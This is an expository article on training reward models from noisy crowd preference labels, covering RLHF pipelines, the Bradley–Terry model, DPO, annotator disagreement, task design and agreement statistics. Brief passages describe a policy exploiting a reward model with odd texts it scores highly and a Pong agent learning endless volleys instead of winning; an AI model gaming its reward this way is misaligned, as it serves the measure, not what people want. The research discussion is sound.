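# Learning from Noisy Preference Labels Given by Non-Expert Crowd Annotators

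## Preference labels, reward models and the crowd

Learning from preferences trains AI systems on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when they want behaviour that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula. They show a person two texts, or two short recordings of behaviour, and store which one the person judges better. The pair is called a comparison, and the stored answer is a preference label. Many of the people who answer are crowd annotators, who are recruited online and have no expertise or long training in the task. Their labels are often wrong and seldom come with a reason, but much research studies how to use them to infer what people want.

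### From a click to a changed policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to teach software agents to play Atari games without letting the agents see the score. In the shooting game BeamRider, for example, a contractor might see two clips, each one to two seconds long, in which the agent's ship shoots an enemy on the left and is shot by one on the right. Contractors were told to choose the clip in which better things happened, so she would press the left arrow key. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

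The program stores the two clips with her choice. If she had pressed the key for a tie, it would have given each clip half the weight, and if she had pressed "can't tell", it would have dropped the comparison. Next it adjusts the reward model, a function that gives each option a score. Here the reward model is a neural network that scores every moment of play from the screen images, and a clip's score is the sum over its moments. The difference between the two clips' scores is the reward gap. Because she chose the left clip, the program widens the gap in that clip's favour. The network works from images, so other clips in which an enemy ship explodes tend to score higher too.

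The last step updates the policy, the system being trained, which in this case chooses the joystick moves. A reinforcement learning algorithm has the policy play, scores its moves with the reward model and makes high-scoring moves more probable. The ship starts to fire at enemies more often. Each click contributes very little to this change, and the runs with human labels used 5,500 clicks per game.

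Labelling, refitting and play happen at the same time, so contractors judge clips from the current policy. In a test with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues instead collected every label at the start of training, and the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless volleys.

Language models go through the same steps, with text in place of clips. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and counted every pair within a ranking as a comparison. (These were real people who had passed a screening test, so they are not an open crowd.) The researchers fitted a reward model r to the comparisons and then trained the policy to make the following quantity large on average:

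r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to it before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from that earlier model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the policy could learn to produce strange texts that no annotator has judged but that the reward model happens to score highly.

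### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores turn into answers. Nearly all of this work uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that A wins is 0.5. A reward gap of 0.85 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 0.70, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

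The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is a sum over all comparisons:

L = −Σ log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

At a gap of 0.85, a label in favour of A adds 0.36 to the loss and a label in favour of B adds 1.21. The label for B also has more than twice the effect on the gap (the derivative of the loss is 0.70 in size for B and 0.30 for A). That is sensible if the label is right and the scores are wrong. But if the label is a mistake, training adjusts the scores to fit it, and the adjustment is largest where the better option is most obvious. At a gap of 4, a contrary label adds about 4.0 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however easy the comparison, so no single label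 can add more than about 3.0.

Labels determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Developers therefore choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that responses written by their contractors score zero on average. This choice is harmless for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that does best under the drift penalty.

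Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same labels and loss without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), so fitting the labels directly raises the policy's probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the curve's predictions with crowd annotators' choices between chat responses. With labels about helpfulness alone, the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies very well. With a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the predictions were slightly too close to 50%. This is good evidence that a reward model can forecast what a crowd will choose, but it doesn't show whether the crowd chose well.

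The Bradley–Terry model also implies an explanation of why people disagree, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each option has one fixed true value, and an annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values and picks the option with the larger total. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution and is independent from one comparison to the next. Disagreement is then random variation around a value that everybody shares. This explanation does not cover a person who clicks without looking or a group that consistently wants something else.

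Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have little data on each response. In a public contest between chatbots, 130 models played more than 26,000 matches each on average, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its score from labels on similar responses. If the one label on a response is wrong, there are no others on that response to correct it.

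### Why developers turn to crowds

Judging a behavior is easier than demonstrating it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 labels, in under an hour, though hardly anyone could have done it by controlling the robot's joints by hand. The researchers gave those labels themselves, while the contractors worked on the standard tasks. *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) compares the annotator to a sports fan, who can appreciate a professional's moves without being able to perform them. If a basic grasp of the task is enough, a very large number of people could be annotators.

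Labels of this kind can also be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same training run cost about $25. Labels for language models cost more, since reading two long responses takes far more than five seconds, and the quantities have grown too. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its *Llama 2* family of language models (2023). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes large, high-quality preference data as expensive and slow to collect, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names cost and operational complexity among the main difficulties. Crowd labels remain in use in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers, and "preference selection"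 is among their tasks in a clause from the card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues such provisions.

Developers who use crowd labels give up knowledge of the people behind them. Zhang and Kashima observe that crowd annotators make mistakes through lack of ability or motivation, and that a developer may know nothing about them beyond an annotator identifier, a code that shows which labels came from the same person. Bai and colleagues recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the freelancing site Upwork, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" means. They hoped that variety would make up for lighter checking, but later found that their annotators agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, and a reward model that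 fits such data well mostly reflects the preferences of those 20 people.

In the Atari experiments, the contractors' labels did about as well on most games as the same number of error-free simulated labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes for the shortfall, including labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling. They had only one human-labelled run per game, so they could not separate these causes.

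### What the word "noise" covers

Researchers often call all such problems noise. The word covers at least three situations that have little in common, and most methods in this field address only one of them.

A label is noisy if it may contradict the judgement it is meant to record. One reason is that the annotator may be mistaken. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying is not helpful, but found that the annotators still often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by opening the links.

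Even a correct label may omit most of what the annotator knows. A click on "left" does not record why the left option was better, or by how much. A label that carries only part of the wanted information is a weak label. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes replacing left, right and equal with a graded scale, to record how much better one option is. The robotics project PlanIt tries to infer the annotator's intention, the unrecorded reason for the label, from crowd labels.

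Other annotators answer sincerely and carefully but use a different criterion. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. The researchers pooled the labels without recording who gave which and fitted a model that assumes a single annotator. It learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes. When simulated annotators preferred either short or long sentences, the trained language model similarly produced too many of medium length.

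An invented example shows why the distinction matters in practice. A user asks a chat model how to renew a passport. Response A is long, lists the documents the user needs and ends with a dead link. Response B is short and correct, with no list or link. Three annotators, Ines, Marek and Joy, all choose A, so the dataset holds three identical labels, but their reasons differ. Ines assumed the link worked and would have chosen B if she had tried it. Marek found that the link was dead but chose A for its list of documents. Joy chose A because she likes thorough answers on any subject.

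Ines's error can be corrected by having someone open the link, asking more people, or giving her labels less weight. None of that helps with Marek, whose verdict is sound but may lead the reward model to credit the link instead of the list. More bare verdicts on the same pair will not correct this. Somebody has to ask for his reason, infer it, or show him pairs that differ only in the link. Joy has made no mistake and her reason is clear, but the system's designers still have to decide whether it should follow her taste, follow other people's, or keep the two separate. Giving her labels less weight, as one might with Ines's, discards a real preference. Treating Ines's error as a matter of taste produces a reward model that gives dead links high scores.

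It is usually hard to tell from real data whether annotators have different preferences or are just careless. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tried to fit several reward-learning methods to labels from a real crowd. No method fitted well, and choosing the comparisons strategically worked no better than choosing them at random. The paper suggests that the labels mix several patterns of preference. That is plausible, but careless clicking would also have worsened the fit, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Some disagreement also arises because the choice is close. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent still disagree a good deal when two texts are similar in quality.

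### Latent variables and expectation–maximization

A common solution is to include the missing information in the statistical model as latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observed and that must be inferred from the data. The reward is already a latent variable, since annotators give verdicts, not scores. A model can add others, such as the correct answer to a comparison, the annotator's reliability, the reason behind a label, or the criterion that a group of annotators applies.

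It would be easy to estimate each person's taste if we knew who gave each coffee label, and to infer who gave each label if we knew the tastes, but we know neither. Expectation–maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the tastes and alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The expectation step uses the current estimate of the two tastes to compute the probability that each person gave each label. A vote for ice-cold over scalding coffee is attributed almost entirely to the iced-coffee drinker, while a vote between two lukewarm cups is split between the two people. The maximization step then refits each person's taste to all the labels, weighted by those probabilities. Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but a bad first guess can lead EM to a poor solution.

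The hidden variable does not always emerge. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without annotator identifiers, but the same approach failed on the sentence-length data.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene used EM to infer correct labels from unreliable judgements and estimate each annotator's error rates at the same time, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) recounts. Their method relies on several people labelling the same item, because someone who keeps disagreeing with otherwise reliable colleagues is probably wrong. Preference data for language models often contain only one label per comparison, so identifying unreliable annotators requires another source of information. *Users as Annotators* proposes having two different language models write the two responses and using the known difference between them.

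## How comparisons are put to untrained annotators

Before annotation begins, the designers of the task choose the annotators, write the instructions, lay out the screen, set the permitted answers and decide what data to store. These choices largely determine whether anyone can later identify an unreliable annotator or tell an error from a difference in taste.

### Annotators and instructions

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then asked them to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before labelling clips from it, because a short clip often makes little sense to someone who has never seen the game. Christiano and colleagues did not report how many contractors took part.

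Five years later, Bai and colleagues invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried the general and international worker populations, whose data looked considerably worse in spot checks, but they did not study this systematically. About 30 "select" workers, roughly half of them hired through Upwork, regularly received the high-priority tasks.

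Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, does not recruit its annotators. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. By comparison, they counted 143 annotators in the data that Bai and colleagues published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of over three million votes. The voters are self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

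Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) took more control over who answered when they built Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They recruited annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity. The choice of annotators can affect the labels. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that when crowd annotators and experts were each unanimous about a comparison, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

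| Collection | Annotators | Question | Size | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors | In which clip do better things happen? | 700 labels per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | One |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | Which response is more helpful and honest (or, in a separate task, more harmful)? | About 162,000 comparisons | One, from the person holding the conversation |
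| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Visitors to a website | Which answer is better? | About 240,000 votes | One, from the person who wrote the prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | People in five countries | Which response do you prefer? | 233,319 comparisons | Ten or more for some 2,600 sets of responses |

Instructions can be specific enough to determine the label. For a simulated robot called Ant, the contractors' guide put standing upright first and used speed only to break ties. The robot performed significantly better when trained on these labels than on error-free simulated ones, apparently because rewarding an upright posture helped it learn. Much of the judgement in the labels therefore came from the researchers who wrote the guide. For the racing game Enduro, the researchers told contractors to favour passing as many cars as possible, but for a variant of the task they told them to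 favour staying level with the other cars, so the same clip of overtaking could be preferred for one task and not the other.

Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. Annotators could then apply criteria the researchers hadn't thought of, but the researchers can't tell from a choice which meaning the annotator had in mind. In the harmlessness task, annotators tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. This let them push the model as far as it would go. However, Bai and colleagues came to believe that it had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have annotators mainly pick the response that improves the conversation.

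Small changes in a question's wording can also affect annotators' answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites survey research on this and contrasts questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" with questions about what most people would find offensive. An annotator could answer the two differently without changing her views.

Coyne surveyed landmark papers on learning from human feedback and found that the reasons for their design choices were often partial, implicit or missing. Among recent model reports, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 at least lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks.

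### What appears on the screen

When annotators compare videos, the designer has to choose the clip length. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors needed a while just to understand a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the judging time grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relationship held. Longer clips gave more information per judgement but less per frame, and single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result on the robotics tasks. Clips of one to two seconds may still have been too confusing in the game Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level.

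In the chat interface that Bai and colleagues built, the annotator wrote a message, saw two responses and chose one to continue the conversation with. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. The annotator knows what she was asking for, which helps her judge the answers. But nobody else has the same conversation, so a second opinion requires a separate round of reviewing.

Designers often hide which system produced which option. To keep reputation from swaying votes, Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, and its operators filter out conversations that name a model or company. Some annotators also favour the option on one side of the screen. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a study in which 100 university students compared AI-written answers with answers from a real discussion platform, with the order shuffled for every item. Shuffling stops this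 bias from consistently helping one system, although it does not remove the bias itself.

Asking several questions about each pair yields more ratings from an annotator who has already looked at it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports on 18 people who compared images on six criteria. Showing all six at once tired them, so each screen asked about three, drawn at random. This kept the annotators' attention but collected only half of the possible ratings for each pair.

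The options on the screen also limit what a label can express. Someone who is grieving and wants religious comfort cannot show this by choosing between two secular replies, and adding more annotators would not reveal it either. To test how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among responses that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but responses from 21 language models to the same prompts in English matched only 41% of them. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Telling a model to write four responses together that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses candidates written together in this way. Another language model classified the responses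 in these tests, with 80–91% accuracy on responses whose values the researchers had already labelled.

### What the annotator may answer

Suppose response A is slightly better than response B, with a reward gap of 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who has to choose between them picks A 52.5% of the time. Her label is close to a coin toss, but in the dataset it looks the same as a label from an easy comparison.

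If the reward model gives both responses the same score, a label for A raises A's score relative to B's, and a label for B lowers it equally strongly. In both cases, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.5 in size. A tie, stored as half a vote for each response, has a derivative of zero at that point. If the scores differ, a tie pulls them together.

When annotators choose at random in close cases, their choices roughly cancel over thousands of comparisons, and the developer has paid for labels that teach the reward model very little. The choices don't cancel if annotators decide close cases by a habit, such as picking the longer response. The reward model then learns the habit, and the policy may learn it too.

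Some designers do not allow ties. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports. They had passed a screening test, so they were not an open crowd. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and each annotator had to pick a winner and explain the choice in one to three sentences. At least three people judged every pair, and the designers relied on a majority vote to handle the remaining ambiguity. This works when one report is slightly better and most people can see it. If the reports really are equal and annotators choose at random, the majority vote is random too, and three annotators all agree a quarter of the time by chance. A two-to-one split is a useful warning that a pair may be close, but it is visible only if the dataset keeps the separate votes.

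A tie button avoids the arbitrary choice, but annotators then have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. They may not use the button much. In the data behind *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators judged each item, and only 7% of about 23,000 answers were neutral. The researchers counted each neutral answer as half a vote for each side. For its test set, *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, had three annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs, with ties allowed, and kept only the 380 on which they reached consensus. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but a test made of them is a poor measure of performance on close cases.

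"Can't tell" means something different from a tie. One of Christiano and colleagues' tasks was to keep a pendulum upright. Contractors were to record a tie if it had fallen in both clips, but they could answer "can't tell" if it was off the side of the screen, and the program then dropped the pair. Without the second option, a contractor who could not see the pendulum and recorded a tie would have trained the reward model to treat the two clips as equally good.

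*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists Chatbot Arena's four buttons as "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". The last button lets annotators distinguish two poor answers from two good ones. A Bradley–Terry fit cannot use this information because it depends only on the difference between two scores, but the information can help someone find prompts that models handle badly.

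Graded answers record how strong a preference is. Bai and colleagues used a graded scale, discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally, whether the preference was mild or strong. Discarding the weakest preferences removes many arbitrary choices, but also the evidence that those responses were close. A slider, as in *The urban right to AI*, allows finer distinctions, but two people who feel equally strongly may place it at different points.

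### Comparing two options or judging one

A main reason for asking people to compare is that they use rating scales differently. A harsh judge and a generous one can give A very different marks and still agree that it beats B. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold so many users to one grading standard.

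Comparisons may also be easier for the reward model to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this with simulated labels. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The simulated labels contained no errors, so the test didn't measure whether people give comparisons or scores more reliably.

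In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed a single AI-generated video on a specific criterion, such as whether a body was deformed, but 55% of the time when they compared two videos. Agreement on the pass/fail question was still higher after a correction for chance. Lian and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on comparisons to pairs of similar quality, where annotators had to make fine distinctions.

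They then turned the verdicts back into comparisons by pairing any video that passed with any that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. A hundred passes and a hundred failures give 10,000 pairs. The pairs don't show which of two passing videos is better. Any mistake in the original verdicts also carries over to the pairs, so a bad video that passes is labeled better than all hundred videos that failed.

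The two findings are compatible because people can agree on whether a hand has six fingers much more easily than on whether an answer deserves seven out of ten. Pass/fail questions suit defects that annotators can name in advance, while comparisons suit overall quality if the options are not too similar.

### Choosing the next comparison

Labels cost money, so developers try to collect them for informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. For every pair they planned to show, they drew about ten candidate pairs and used all three models to predict the winner of each. Contractors saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) selects pairs in a similar way for a simulated crowd.

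Choosing the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most favours pairs that are hard for people to judge. Suppose three models estimate the reward gap between A and B as −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for one pair. Their predicted probabilities that A wins are then 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62. For another pair they estimate 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which gives 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The estimated gaps are equally spread in both cases, but the probabilities are spread about 13 times as widely for the first pair, so the method tends to choose it. If the estimates are roughly right, an annotator's answer on that pair is nearly random.

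Models can also disagree about a pair that any person would find easy, for example because it shows a behaviour absent from their training data, and a label for such a pair is very valuable. The variance of the predictions does not distinguish this case from a near-tie. Christiano and colleagues called their selection method a crude approximation, and in tests with simulated labels it did worse than random selection on some tasks. With real annotators, the extra errors on close pairs are a further drawback. Error rates measured on pairs selected this way also tend to overstate how often the same annotators err on ordinary pairs.

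Chatbot Arena favours pairings of models for which another vote would most improve the estimate of the win rate. These models tend to be closely matched. In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, Chiang and colleagues found that this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, while random selection needed 6,800. The saving was small for the models' overall scores (16,400 votes against 17,200). Close contests do less harm here than in reward modelling because the site collects many votes on each pairing and can average out the noise. It weights each vote in inverse proportion to the pairing's chance of selection, so that frequently chosen pairings do not dominate the ranking.

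Even without deliberate selection, comparisons can become harder as training goes on. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted annotators' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. They suggest several reasons, including that two very good responses tend to have similar scores and are difficult to tell apart.

### What the dataset has to keep

In the passport example, Ines, Marek and Joy all preferred response A. A dataset might store only the vote count, "A, three votes to none". This is enough to train a reward model, but checking whether Ines keeps choosing responses with dead links requires annotator identifiers. Estimating her reliability with a method like Dawid and Skene's also requires repeated labels.

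Many public datasets do not combine several people's judgments of the same item with a record of who gave each one, according to Chhan and colleagues, who give cost as one reason. Jha looked for datasets to compare groups of annotators and had to reject two well-known ones, PRISM and HelpSteer2. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores for single responses and does not show who gave them. The database entry that Christiano and colleagues describe contains two clips and an answer, but does not identify the contractor who gave it.

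Identifiers and overlap aren't enough to estimate annotators' reliability if each person gives only a handful of labels. Chatbot Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is far too few. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each true answer (A, B or tie) leads each annotator to record each possible answer. This means estimating six numbers per person without knowing the true answers.

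MultiPref is one of the few datasets that meet these needs. Its 227 annotators labeled 10,461 comparisons between language model responses, and each comparison has two labels from crowd annotators and two from experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes an experiment that used one of the four labels, chosen at random, for each training comparison to imitate how developers typically collect data.

Developers can cover more kinds of response by collecting only one label per comparison. A budget of 10,000 labels covers 10,000 comparisons with one label each, or 2,500 with four, but the repeated labels let the developer check the annotators. Community Alignment combines the two approaches by collecting ten or more labels for some sets of responses and fewer for the rest. It also includes written explanations for 44% of its annotations, which give reasons that the labels alone don't show.

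## How unreliable the labels are, and why

If a dataset keeps each annotator's separate answers, researchers can measure how reliable those answers are. They can compare an answer with another annotator's, with the same person's answer on another day, or with an answer they have reason to trust. The percentages are easy to misread because they come from these different comparisons, and the same people can do well on one and badly on another.

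### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same answer, and it can differ from their accuracy. Suppose Ines and Joy each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%, which is lower than their 80% accuracy.

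Estimating accuracy from agreement requires further assumptions. Bai and colleagues' annotators agreed with the company's researchers 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75% of the time. Agreement can also come entirely from shared habits. Two people who always choose the longer response will always agree, but they are right only when the longer response is better.

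Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate expected if both annotators kept their overall proportions of answers but assigned them to comparisons at random. If Ines and Joy each choose A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and their 68% becomes a kappa of 0.36. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For graded answers, researchers often use a weighted kappa. The quadratic version counts a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" on a five-point scale sixteen times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators, even if each has judged only some of the items.

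Correcting agreement for chance can also mislead. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa is 0 because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. A low kappa may mean that annotators disagree, or only that they gave almost every item the same answer.

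Asking the same person twice measures consistency. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chat responses after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. When the first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences.

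Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first, though that is a generous margin on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators who repeat their own ratings but differ from one another are probably applying different criteria, while random error better explains annotators who contradict themselves.

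### Measured rates

Researchers can measure the accuracy of labels in games because the score shows which performance was better. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown and colleagues (2019) showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of videos of an agent playing one of eight Atari games and asked which showed the better performance. They collected six labels per pair and used the most common one, dropping pairs where two answers tied for first place or "Not Sure" won. Depending on the game, between 63% and 88% of the remaining labels matched the true scores.

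This is the source of the 12–37% range of human error rates that Chhan and colleagues cite. The range is for pooled labels after doubtful pairs were removed, and single workers were probably less accurate. If all six workers were equally good, erred independently and never answered "Not Sure", each was right only about 55% to 67% of the time. If they all misjudged the same videos, single workers were about as accurate as the pooled labels. Their actual accuracy was probably between these two estimates. Chhan and colleagues gave most of their simulated annotators individual error rates between 15% and 40%, so their simulated crowds may be more reliable than the real one.

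Most tasks have no score to check labels against, so researchers compare annotators with each other or with an expert. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech on TikTok, and *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowds with experts, although neither collected preferences.

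| Source | Task | Annotators | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Which video shows better play? | Mechanical Turk workers, six labels pooled | Match with game score | 63–88% |
| Bai and colleagues | Which chat response is better? | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | Match with company researchers | About 63% |
| Lian and colleagues | Which AI-generated video is better? | Five annotators | Raw agreement | 55% |
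| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Which chat response is better? (MultiPref) | Crowd annotators and experts | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness scores, turned into preferences (HelpSteer2) | About 1,000 US crowd annotators | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Jha | Which chat response is better? (MultiPref) | Two experts per comparison | Raw agreement, ties included | 49.9% |
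| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which chat response would you rather receive? | Ten people, asked again after three days | Same response preferred | 68.0% |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Is this hate speech? | Crowd annotators, three per item | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43 |
| *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* | How empathic is this response? | Crowd annotators against experts | Weighted kappa | 0.10–0.63, median 0.33 |

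In MultiPref, two crowd annotators and two experts judged every pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. *ResponseRank* explains that an expert here is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. All the annotators came from the recruitment site Prolific, so the groups may differ little except in education.

Jha found that the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. About a quarter of MultiPref's labels are ties, so in some of these cases one expert chose a winner and the other chose a tie. To compare experts with crowd annotators without settling split votes, Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd annotators agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, including 9.2% on which they chose opposite winners. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous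 comparisons tend to be easier. On the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for split votes.

Random error alone could produce a similar figure, even if experts and crowd annotators apply the same standard. Leaving ties aside, if two pairs of interchangeable annotators are each right 82% of the time individually and err independently, a pair that agrees is right about 95% of the time. When both pairs agree internally, they reach opposite verdicts about 9% of the time. Showing that experts apply a different standard would require more reversals between crowd and experts than between randomly formed pairs of annotators.

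The reversals mostly cancel out in averages over thousands of comparisons. Crowd and expert labels ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order, partly because there were so few models. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the annotators would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. Jha suspects that the reversals matter more for reward models, which learn from individual labels, but did not test this.

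### Why close pairs produce errors

Careful annotators who share a standard still make many mistakes when the options are close. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward gap multiplied by her ability, β. She guesses at random when β = 0, and her accuracy approaches 100% as β grows. With β = 1, she picks the better option 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. Her overall accuracy therefore depends on how often each gap occurs.

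Sun and colleagues work out a special case in which one language model writes both responses and the scores of its responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The gap between two scores is then also normal and centred on zero, so small gaps are the most common. If the gap multiplied by β has a variance of 1, the annotator's average accuracy is about 67.5%. This scaled gap is below 1 in 68% of pairs. The annotator is right at most 73% of the time on these pairs, which account for about 82% of the wrong labels. Only 5% of pairs have a scaled gap above 2.

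Sun and colleagues give a figure of 67.5% for a variance of 1 in each response's score, which appears to be a slip. The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of either, so the correct figure is about 72.5%. The argument is the same with either number.

Two annotators who fit the 67.5% case would agree on about 59% of comparisons, which is close to the rates for chat responses and videos in the table. Agreement can therefore be low even when annotators are attentive and share the same preferences, although this doesn't show that the real crowds were like that. Accuracy depends only on the product of ability and gap, so a developer can raise it with either better annotators or more varied responses. If the variance is ten times as large, accuracy rises to about 84%. Sun and colleagues suggest widening the gaps by comparing responses to different prompts.

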